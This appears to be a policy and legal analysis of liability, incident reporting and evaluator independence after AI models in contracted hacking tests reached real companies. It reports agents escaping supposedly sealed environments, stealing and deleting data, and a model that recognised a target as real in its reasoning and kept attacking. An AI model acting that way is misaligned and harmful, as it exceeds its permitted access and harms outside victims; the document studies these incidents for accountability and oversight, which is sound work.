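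A broader trigger could produce many reports. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. To avoid overwhelming the state, a law could require an urgent report only when a model gets into an outsider's system without permission, and a quarterly list of lesser failures. The number of people hurt would then affect the state's response, but the developer could not use that number as a reason not to report.

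### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California allows 15 days. But the amended Act's definition of a critical safety incident closely follows California's, so a break-in like those at Irregular would probably not have to be reported in New York either.

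The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 was broader. It covered a model acting on its own without a user's request, and critical failures of technical controls, if the event provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. An open test network that let a model attack real companies would have been much more likely to qualify. Dropping the broader wording brought New York's law in line with California's, but the state lost a useful warning as a result.

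Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require large developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Like the California and New York laws, it targets developers, so a company such as Irregular would come under scrutiny mainly through its customers. An auditor could ask how a developer confirms that its outside tests are isolated and request the results for a few of them.

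The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The accompanying Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines for the first report: two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other kinds of harm.

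A break-in like those at Irregular is more likely to be reportable in Europe than in California. One model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. If the data belonged to people in the EU, the developer might have to treat this as a breach of data protection law, and therefore of fundamental rights. The Code's five-day category also mentions cyberattacks. But the Act's definition doesn't list them separately, so a developer could argue that a small intrusion, even a successful one, was not serious enough to report.

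The Act generally excludes research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market, apart from testing in real-world conditions. No court has decided whether a test meant as a simulation becomes a real-world test once the model attacks a real company. A developer might argue that it doesn't, while a regulator might argue that it does. The Code supports the regulator's side, because it calls for companies to manage risks throughout a model's life.

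The Code also calls for qualified independent evaluators to test signatories' most capable models, with some exceptions. The developer remains responsible for reporting incidents, as in California. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code. Meta declined to sign in 2025, so it would be bound by the Act but not by the Code's deadlines. The Commission could not fine general-purpose model providers under the Act until 2 August 2026, a few days after Anthropic's disclosure.

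### How the delays in 2026 compare with the deadlines

Anthropic had identified its first three incidents by Friday 24 July. The table shows when the first report would have been due if each deadline had applied to those incidents and started that day.

| Rule | Time allowed | Due by | What Anthropic had done by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA, initial notification | 24 hours | 25 July | Stopped all its cyber evaluations |
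| American bank rule | 36 hours | 26 July at the latest | The same |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | 27 July | Notified Irregular and tried to reach the three victims |
| EU Code, cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 29 July | The same |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | 8 August | Published its account, on 30 July |

These deadlines are for telling a public authority, and Anthropic did not mention doing so in its July account. It told the victims within three days and the public within six, which is faster than California requires for far worse events. It would still have been late under the banking rules, which do not give banks extra time for weekends.

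OpenAI also took six days to publish after Irregular warned it on 29 July. Google had its warning by the end of July but did not publicly confirm its incidents until 18 September. None of the deadlines in the table would have required Google to publish, because a confidential report would have been enough. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the state's annual summaries will be anonymous.

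All these periods begin when a company becomes aware of an incident or decides that it qualifies. The January break-in went unnoticed until August, and Anthropic could have met every deadline in the table by reporting it then. A developer that never searched its transcripts would miss no deadlines, because it would not know about the incidents. DORA reduces this problem by also requiring financial firms to monitor their systems for unusual activity. SB 53 requires large developers only to describe and follow their own approach to identifying critical incidents.

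Using an evaluator can lengthen the delay. If an evaluator noticed a break-in and told no one for a month, the developer could argue that its 15-day period had not begun. A court might treat the evaluator's knowledge as the developer's, particularly if the evaluator was acting as the developer's agent. Legislators could remove this uncertainty by requiring evaluators to tell developers at once and by starting the 15-day period when either company learns of the incident.

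More importantly, these AI reporting duties require a developer to notify public authorities, but not the company its model attacked. Notifying that company can matter legally as well as practically. Under the EU's general data protection law, for example, a company that learns of a personal data breach usually has 72 hours to tell its regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The company cannot start that process until it knows about the breach. Anthropic had reached only two of its three victims when it published its account.

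### Suing for negligence

A victim in the United States or England would probably consider a negligence claim first. The victim would have to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a loss for which the law allows compensation.

Carelessness may be the easiest part to prove. Irregular left routes to the internet open, and Anthropic told its model, without checking, that there were none. American courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent, an approach Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Suppose a network test costs $2,000 a round and would remove a 1% chance of a break-in that does $500,000 of damage. The test would prevent $5,000 of expected harm, so skipping it would look unreasonable.

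Before July 2026, a developer might have persuaded a jury that the harm was unforeseeable because nobody expected a routine exercise to reach a real company. That argument is much weaker now that four developers have reported incidents. Monroy warned in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat a model's unexpected behaviour as foreseeable evidence of poor safeguards.

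The type of loss may be a bigger obstacle for a victim. Hiring investigators, replacing credentials and losing a week's sales are financial losses, and courts often refuse to award these in negligence unless the defendant also injured someone or damaged property. In 2019, California's Supreme Court rejected negligence claims by businesses that lost income because of a large gas leak but suffered no physical damage. Deleted records might count as damaged property, but it is harder to argue that copied records do.

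Under section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI cannot avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The section could apply to Anthropic as the developer and perhaps to Irregular as a user. The victim still has to prove its case, and the defendant can still dispute causation or blame someone else.

The victim's own poor security could also reduce its award. Several of the models got in by guessing weak passwords or using exposed credentials. If a California jury found the victim 20% responsible for a $100,000 loss, the victim would receive $80,000.

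### Can a developer blame its contractor?

A company that hires an independent contractor is not usually liable for the contractor's carelessness, because the contractor controls how it does its own work. If an electrician driving to a job at a shop hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian has a claim against the electrician, not the shop.

This rule does not excuse a developer's own mistakes. If Anthropic was careless in choosing or instructing Irregular, or in supervising its own model, a victim could sue Anthropic directly. That claim would probably be stronger than one based only on Irregular's conduct, because Anthropic wrote the inaccurate prompt and held the transcripts.

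American courts also make exceptions for dangerous work. A client may be liable for a contractor's negligence if the job poses a special risk to outsiders without particular precautions. Demolition next to a busy street is a typical example. Testing a model's hacking ability with reduced safeguards seems to fit, because it needs isolation as a precaution, and the lack of isolation caused the harm.

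The special danger of a hacking test is that the model will attack something real, and an evaluator that leaves the network open has failed to guard against it. A developer would probably call this configuration error ordinary carelessness, as unrelated to that danger as the electrician's bad driving was to his work, but it is closer to a demolition firm forgetting to close the street.

English law is less favourable to victims. In *Biffa Waste Services v Maschinenfabrik Ernst Hese* (2008), the Court of Appeal kept the exception for activities that are exceptionally dangerous whatever precautions people take. A properly sealed test is fairly safe, so it would probably not qualify, and a victim would have to prove that the developer itself was negligent.

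Strict liability would go further than these exceptions, because a defendant pays for certain kinds of harm even if it was careful. American courts apply it to a few uncommon activities, such as blasting, that remain highly dangerous despite reasonable care. Developers could argue that good isolation makes their tests safe. A victim could answer that OpenAI's models found an unknown flaw and escaped an environment that was meant to be isolated, which suggests that care may not be enough. Courts have not yet settled which argument is right.

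In *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, Kahn (2026) reports that strict liability for AI companies is gaining support, but that it might not work, could curtail open-source development and might push AI companies into competing with their own customers. Most of these objections concern models that the public uses. A narrower rule could make developers pay whenever a model with reduced safeguards breaks into an outsider's system during a test. It would not affect people who share or build on open models. It might discourage some testing, but developers could reduce their expected payments by sealing the test environment instead of testing less.

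Retained responsibility in banking is similar in effect to a non-delegable duty, which a company can pay someone else to perform but must still answer for. A statute or rule makes banks owe this responsibility to a regulator. Someone harmed by an outside AI test would have to persuade a court to recognise a non-delegable duty, or wait for a legislature to create one.

### Computer-misuse law depends on intent

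The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and lets victims sue. Its definition of loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to a break-in and restoring data, which a negligence claim might not cover. The victim usually has to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

Intent is the obstacle to establishing liability. In *AI Gone Rogue*, a client alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) wrote that no court had addressed how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion. They thought a victim or prosecutor could plausibly allege recklessness against a company that switched off a capable model's safeguards and left it connected to outside networks.

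That theory is weaker for Irregular's tests than for the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI knew its environment had one link to the outside, through a proxy that its models exploited, while Anthropic believed its environment had none. The relevant part of the statute also requires the defendant to access the computer intentionally, and applies recklessness only to the resulting damage. A developer that meant its model to attack a fictional machine could argue that it never intended to access a real one.

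Cohen and colleagues mention two older cases that may help a victim. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program spread across university and military computers and did more damage than he had planned. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a court allowed a claim that a remote software update had damaged a car's system. But Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers and Porsche meant to send the update, whereas Anthropic and Irregular apparently meant to keep the model away from real systems.

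In all four matching-name runs, Claude Opus 4.7 identified the system as real in its written reasoning and continued. If an employee had done this, a court could consider the employee's knowledge and might attribute it to the employer. No court has decided whether a model's written reasoning can count as a company's intent. If it can, a developer might be liable for a decision that nobody at the company made or saw.

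The statute also bars civil claims for negligent design of software. A defendant might argue that this exclusion covers a badly configured test environment or a badly trained model. The victim would then have to show that its complaint was about the intrusion rather than the design.

British law poses a similar problem for prosecutors, because the basic hacking offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires the offender to know that the access is unauthorised. Such requirements make hacking law hard to apply to honest mistakes, and it would be worrying if an engineer could face prison for misreading a firewall setting. The law is easier to apply when a company learns that its model has reached a real system and lets it continue.

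In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The order affects which cases prosecutors pursue, but not what the statute requires them to prove. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision to lower safeguards, who approved it and what containment they relied on, because a documented risk assessment can help rebut a charge of recklessness. The record would also help a victim if it showed that nobody had checked the containment.

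### Dividing the cost between the two companies

A victim can sue without first working out how much of its loss each company caused. In California, for example, it can generally recover all its financial losses from any defendant that shares the blame. That defendant can then ask the others to contribute.

Suppose a victim proves $1 million in financial losses, and a jury finds the evaluator 60% responsible and the developer 40%. The victim can collect the full $1 million from the developer, which can seek $600,000 from the evaluator. If the evaluator can pay only $200,000, the developer bears the remaining $800,000, twice its $400,000 share. An indemnity or liability cap may change how the two companies split the cost.

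This rule protects victims if the evaluator runs out of money. It also gives the developer a financial reason to check the evaluator's network, which partly makes up for the lack of a regulator. The incentive works only if victims find out about the break-in and can afford to sue.

Suing the evaluator may be harder for practical reasons. ComplexDiscovery reports that Irregular is based in Tel Aviv. Victims elsewhere would first have to show that their local court had authority over the company. Most would probably prefer to sue a large American developer, even if they thought the evaluator was more to blame.

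### Lawsuits and official inquiries

The legal action so far mostly concerns developers' own tests. Hugging Face, which had the clearest grievance, began by asking OpenAI for a complete record of what the agents had done and $100 million worth of computing power, rather than by suing. OpenAI had agreed to neither when The Next Web published *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. The request for records was sensible, because a victim cannot be sure it has repaired everything until it knows what the model did.

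Others have since gone to court in California.

| Plaintiff and date | Defendants | Main claim |
|---|---|---|
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, September 2026 | OpenAI | The Hugging Face break-in violated California's computer crime law |
| Four nonprofits, November 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX | Developing AI that the companies cannot control is an unfair business practice |
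| California's Attorney General, November 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI misled the public, tested dangerous models without proper safeguards and created a public nuisance |

LASST relies on a state law against knowingly accessing a computer, or causing someone to access it, without permission. Its broader position, quoted in Lotz's *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026), is that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the complaint cites section 1714.46 to prevent OpenAI from blaming its agents. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". The case could show how broadly the section applies, but even if it stops OpenAI from blaming its agents, a court might still reject the claim by finding that OpenAI did not act "knowingly".

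The state's case bears more directly on how to run a test. The Attorney General argues that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI put models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. If a court accepts this argument, victims of contracted tests will probably use it too. A developer that had relied on an evaluator could respond that it did not know the environment was flawed, and the court would then have to consider whether the developer should have checked.

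The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation by withholding details of other incidents. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). No court has ruled on these allegations, but they show why a clear reporting duty would be useful, because the state had to demand facts that a broader version of SB 53 would have required OpenAI to send.

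The nonprofits' case is the only one of the three that names Anthropic, Google and Meta, whose models also caused harm in Irregular's environments. It seeks an order restraining the companies, not compensation for victims. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The known losses from Irregular's tests are far smaller, so insurers could probably cover similar ones. Anthropic has also told investors that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question (Kovacs, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, 2026).

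The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is also investigating. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that people at other AI companies received similar demands.

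The FTC is using its power over unfair or deceptive business practices, so it does not need an AI-specific law. It could ask whether a company's public promises about secure testing were true, and a developer that had promised isolation without checking it might have trouble defending that promise. An investigation does not establish wrongdoing, and the agency has limited power to obtain money for victims in a case like this. Anthropic has said that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

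None of the three lawsuits names Irregular as a defendant. In August, Martin asked Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta whether any victims were considering legal action, or whether the police had contacted the companies. None of the four companies answered. Anthropic's July account describes helping the organisations it had reached to repair the damage but does not mention compensation. A victim that sued could ask the court to make Anthropic and Irregular produce their contract and the test specification, which might show who had agreed to close the network. A private settlement would probably keep those documents secret.

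## Is an evaluator a vendor to be supervised or a check on the developer?

A bank can inspect its vendors, direct their work and dismiss them. A developer with the same powers over an evaluator would be more likely to catch an open network there, but it could also use those powers against an evaluator whose results it disliked. If an evaluator reported, three weeks before a launch, that a new model could break into hospital networks, the developer could demand a fresh security audit, shorten the remaining tests or hire another company next time. Any of these would look like ordinary vendor management.

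Even if the developer never does this, an evaluator that depends on repeat business can predict that a harsh report might lose it business. The finance industry reduces this problem by separating the people who do a bank's work from the people who check it.

### The provider, the auditor and the supervisor

An outsourced provider does work for a bank's managers. An external auditor checks the accounts the managers prepare, so that shareholders and lenders can rely on the accounts. The bank's supervisor is its regulator.

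| | Outsourced provider | External auditor | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it | The bank's managers | Shareholders or independent directors | The law |
| Who pays it | The bank, at a negotiated price | The bank, at a fee that independent directors oversee | Often the banks, through compulsory fees |
| Who directs its work | The bank | The auditor, following professional standards | The supervisor |
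| Who can dismiss it | The bank's managers | Shareholders or independent directors | Nobody at the bank |
| Who learns its findings | The bank | The public can read its opinion | Mostly the supervisor and the bank |

Banks often pay for all three, so who pays does not determine whether a checker is independent. A supervisor is protected because a bank cannot negotiate the fee or switch supervisors, though American banks have sometimes switched by changing their type of licence. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved from the OCC to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency. Congress abolished that office after the financial crisis.

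The auditor is harder to protect, because the company it audits is its client. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned slightly more from Enron for consulting and other services than for the audit. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. In companies listed on American stock exchanges, a committee of independent directors now hires, pays and oversees the auditor. The Act also bars auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and the partner in charge must hand over to someone else after five years.

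A listed company can dismiss its auditor, but it must announce the change within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements over accounting. The former auditor then states publicly whether it agrees with what the company disclosed. An AI developer can currently stop using an evaluator without telling anyone, but developers could adopt the same rule immediately.

### What went wrong with credit ratings

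Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors originally paid for the ratings, but in the 1970s the agencies began charging the borrowers. Before 2008, banks that packaged home loans into bonds could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and then hire the most generous. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006, and that Moody's later downgraded 83% of them. The agencies also had poor models and underestimated how far house prices could fall, so the payment system explains only part of the failure.

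A developer that hires several evaluators and publishes only the most favorable result distorts the published result, even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose three evaluators measure the same dangerous skill, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of five percentage points. If the developer publishes only the lowest estimate, the published figure will be about 4.2 points too low on average. Developers could prevent this by registering each outside test with a third party before it starts and reporting every result.

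A stronger remedy is to take the choice away from the company under examination. In 2010 Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study a system for assigning rating agencies to certain bonds, but the commission never adopted one. Good evidence for the idea comes from a pollution experiment that Esther Duflo and three other economists published in 2013. They studied industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each plant normally chose and paid its own pollution auditor. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common pool and had other people recheck some readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report illegal pollution as legal, and the plants went on to pollute less. Because the researchers changed several things at once, we can't tell how much the payment mattered.

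Random assignment of evaluators would be less effective in AI testing because the same few evaluators would keep working with the same few developers. It would still prevent a developer from choosing the most lenient evaluator.

### METR's access to Anthropic

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. He wrote that the arrangement "has precedent in the banking industry", where supervisors sometimes work inside a bank. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six people, and Anthropic gave them equipment and workspace.

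Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR chooses its conclusions and Anthropic cannot veto their publication. But Anthropic could remove some of the evidence by redacting any non-public information, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerns the danger that AI will speed up AI research. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material.

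METR used its access to examine how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company between 12 August and 29 October and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

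The access still produced findings that Anthropic had not volunteered. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of the same report was less certain and called a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. It also thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. An evaluator that Anthropic fully controlled would probably not have published either point.

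However, outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning. In late November, the chair of a House of Commons committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. Anthropic refused to supply the full report or the missing information because doing so could help competitors, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

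Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors is weakest on confidentiality. Bank supervisors also keep most of what they learn secret, but they can order a bank to fix a problem without telling the public. METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything, so publication is its main source of influence. A redaction can therefore remove much of METR's influence, even if it would barely hinder a bank supervisor.

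### The negotiations over publication

Amodei promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed the evaluators' editorial independence a few days later. In private, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies worried that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals.

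The worry is reasonable, but some of the proposed remedies would weaken the check. One would have a developer's employees observe the evaluators at work, which could make staff less candid when evaluators interview them. Another would bar an evaluator's embedded team from working at two developers at once. This would protect secrets, but the team would depend more on a single developer and be less able to notice a fault that several share.

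*OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports both companies' responses. Anthropic said that evaluators it already works with control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI denied seeking approval over full reports and said that its practice is to remove confidential information. Anthropic's policy protects its existing evaluators, which need protection less than new organisations do, because a new organisation has no reputation to defend and more reason to accept changes.

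In an earlier investigation, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the Hugging Face break-in. Radar Digital reports that they changed their draft's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI commented on it. The two groups also wrote that, apart from the exclusions they identified, they had left out nothing relevant to their conclusions. Auditors also show clients their drafts, and correcting factual errors helps everyone. Changes in emphasis are harder for outsiders to judge, so an evaluator could keep the draft it sent the developer and let an independent reviewer compare it with the published version.

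### Accenture's paid role

Anthropic's other main embedded evaluator is Accenture, a large consulting company. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will lead the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards and assessing whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

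Anthropic will pay for the work directly, though it would prefer money from a shared pool or a government. Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). It is a supplier to Anthropic, a major customer, and an adviser to other businesses on using AI. A report that Claude was unsafe could embarrass Accenture before its own clients, but relying on Claude also gives Accenture a strong reason to learn about its faults.

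Even if Accenture received all of Anthropic's $1 billion, the average of $200 million a year would be only about 0.3% of its annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Enron's fees were also less than 1% of Arthur Andersen's revenue, but the partners who looked after Enron had much more to lose than the firm did. So it matters whether the careers of Accenture's evaluators depend on keeping Anthropic happy.

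Anthropic wrote that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility", which is close to the rule that banks retain responsibility for work they outsource. That is the right position for a company hiring a vendor, but it doesn't make the vendor independent.

### How independent is METR?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands and can end METR's access at any time. METR refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges values in the millions of dollars. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding to Coefficient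 Giving, a philanthropic organisation whose main funders invest in Anthropic, but concedes that there is no proof anyone originally intended that money for METR.

The most serious of these problems is that Anthropic can end METR's access. METR could hire more people and move out of its shared building, but it would still need Anthropic's permission for access. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, makes a similar criticism of AEF-1, a standard written by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators that includes METR. He argues that the standard cannot stop a developer from using the prospect of future access to influence a current report. The standard also overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers.

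METR can answer some of this criticism. By its own account, it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it could survive without free model use. It has published conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic. Critics also accuse it of failing to fill a role that it has not always claimed. METR wrote in an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. Much of Gyges's evidence also came from METR's disclosures about its own staff.

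Other evaluators have similar ties. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI systems, received 32% of its 2025 revenue as donations from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. Transluce accepts no money that would give a funder editorial control. Disclosing the figures lets readers take the conflict of interest into account but doesn't remove it. Few people can do this work, and many of them have worked for developers, so independence rules as strict as those for accountants might leave nobody eligible. Waiting periods before staff move between developers and evaluators would be more practical.

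Familiarity has also caused trouble in banking. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's supervision for its president and found that its staff were too deferential to the banks, even though they had legal powers and public salaries. Working inside a company gives a checker better information but also makes them more likely to see things as the company does.

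### Doubts about outside evaluation itself

Some critics are more concerned with the purpose of outside evaluation than with METR. The law professor Evelyn Aswad questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight (Aswad, 2026, *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*). The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital rights group, warns that a badly designed system might protect AI companies more than people. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour.

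A developer that sets the scope of an evaluation could cause the same problem without changing the evaluator's conclusions. If it pays for a test of whether a model can write malware but doesn't ask the evaluator to check whether its test environments are sealed, the evaluator can publish an honest and reassuring report that leaves out the danger. The forum essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* goes further and argues that evaluations move the burden of proof away from AI companies. But the burden stays with the developer if it has to delay a release whenever a test is missing or inconclusive.

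In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Financial auditors compare accounts with settled standards, but researchers have no agreed way to measure the risk that people lose control of AI. Cotra therefore wants companies to make the evidence public so that others can challenge it. This argument is a good reason to be suspicious of redactions, but it applies less to containment, because an engineer can determine fairly reliably whether a machine can reach the internet.

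### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes making evaluators more like financial auditors. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor does | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly examines particular systems and relies heavily on information from the company | The best existing practice, and the recommended starting point |
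| AAL-2 | Gets more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less on trust while examining the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's autumn work at Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, since METR saw internal data and interviewed staff. But it focused on one question, whereas AAL-2 calls for a broader view of the company. A test that only measures a model's hacking ability, like Irregular's, belongs nearer the bottom of the AAL scale, and its score should not reassure anyone about how the developer manages its risks.

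The levels describe how much an auditor can see, and Brundage and colleagues treat independence separately. They want auditors to disclose financial relationships and observe waiting periods when moving to or from the industry. They also want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Under their proposal, a nonprofit body with government-approved standards would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. America has had a similar body for company auditors since the Enron scandal. Some of Brundage's co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organisations that might do the audits.

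The paper proposes that the public see a redacted report while the company's board, its executives and sometimes a regulator receive the full one. This could resolve Anthropic's dispute with the Commons committee, because a regulator with a duty of secrecy could read the missing evidence and tell Parliament whether it supported METR's conclusions.

An auditor of this kind could also examine how a developer supervises its vendors. The developer would check Irregular's network, and the auditor would check that the developer had done so. The developer would remain responsible for Irregular, but the auditor would be able to criticise the developer.

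### Dividing containment from findings

The same organisation can be both a vendor and a check. METR investigates developers, but it also runs tests in its own environments. METR (2026) reported that an initial scan found no evidence that models had attacked third parties during those tests. The same post described two attempts by outsiders to get into METR's systems. In one, they stole a key for using public models. A developer that gives METR an unreleased model has good reason to ask about METR's security, even though METR's conclusions should be independent.

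It therefore makes more sense to assign control of each decision separately than to give one organisation control of them all. A bank can require its auditor's staff to wear badges and protect customer records without telling them what to write in their report. Similarly, a developer could require the evaluator to work on a sealed network but have no say over the score.

| Decision | Who should control it | Protection against misuse |
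|---|---|---|
| Isolation, monitoring and emergency stops | The developer and the evaluator can each insist on stricter measures | They record the reason, and the evaluator reports any effect on the results |
| Tasks, grading and conclusions | The evaluator | The developer can correct factual errors |
| Redactions | The developer proposes them | An independent reviewer settles disputes |
| Date of publication | The evaluator, after a fixed period for repairs | The period ends automatically |
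| Dismissal | The developer | It publishes its reasons, and the evaluator can reply |

DORA's rules on penetration tests divide responsibility partly in this way. A bank hires the testers and manages the risk to its systems, but its regulator approves the scope beforehand, so the bank cannot quietly leave out the system it is most worried about. The regulator also certifies afterwards that the test met the requirements. Until AI developers have a comparable regulator, an independent reviewer could approve the scope of the most dangerous tests.

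The division becomes difficult when the finding is about containment. If an evaluator discovers that a developer's network is open, the developer could call the whole report a security secret. The developer may need a few weeks to fix the problem before attackers read about it, but after that the secrecy mainly protects its reputation. If the evaluator's own network was open, as Irregular's was, someone else should write the account.

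Containment rules can also lower a model's score, so a cautious developer could add restrictions until a dangerous model looked harmless. The evaluator should report the restrictions with the result and be free to call the test inconclusive.

### Stopping a test just as the results turn bad

A developer must be able to halt a test at once when a model threatens outsiders. In a hacking test, though, the event that gives the best reason to stop may also be the most alarming result. When OpenAI's models escaped their environment and reached Hugging Face, the escape was both a reason to halt the test and evidence of a dangerous skill.

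Suppose a model would succeed in 20 of 100 runs if nobody interfered. The developer halts ten runs after alarms, and eight of those would have succeeded. An evaluator that discards the halted runs will report 12 successes out of 90, or 13%, when the true rate is 20%. It should report a range, counting the halted runs first as failures and then as successes. That gives 12% to 22%, which includes the true rate and shows how much the halts could affect the result.

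Even an honest developer would tend to stop the runs with the most worrying results, because a more successful run involves more break-ins and so more chances to set off an alarm. The pattern of halts would therefore not prove that the developer had acted in bad faith.

The two companies can remove much of the doubt about why a run was stopped before the test begins. They can agree on the events that end a run, such as any connection to an outside address, and have software stop it automatically. The people watching for other dangers should not see the running score or work for the team launching the model. Even with the score hidden, live transcripts will sometimes show that the model has succeeded at a task, so anyone who stops a run by hand should record the reason within an hour or so and keep the logs that prompted the decision.

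The evaluator should keep all the results it collected before the developer stopped the test, and be free to publish the fact that the developer stopped it. An outside engineer could decide when the environment is safe enough to resume. If the test has not resumed by the planned release date, the developer should treat the missing result as a reason to wait, because otherwise it could gain from a false alarm.

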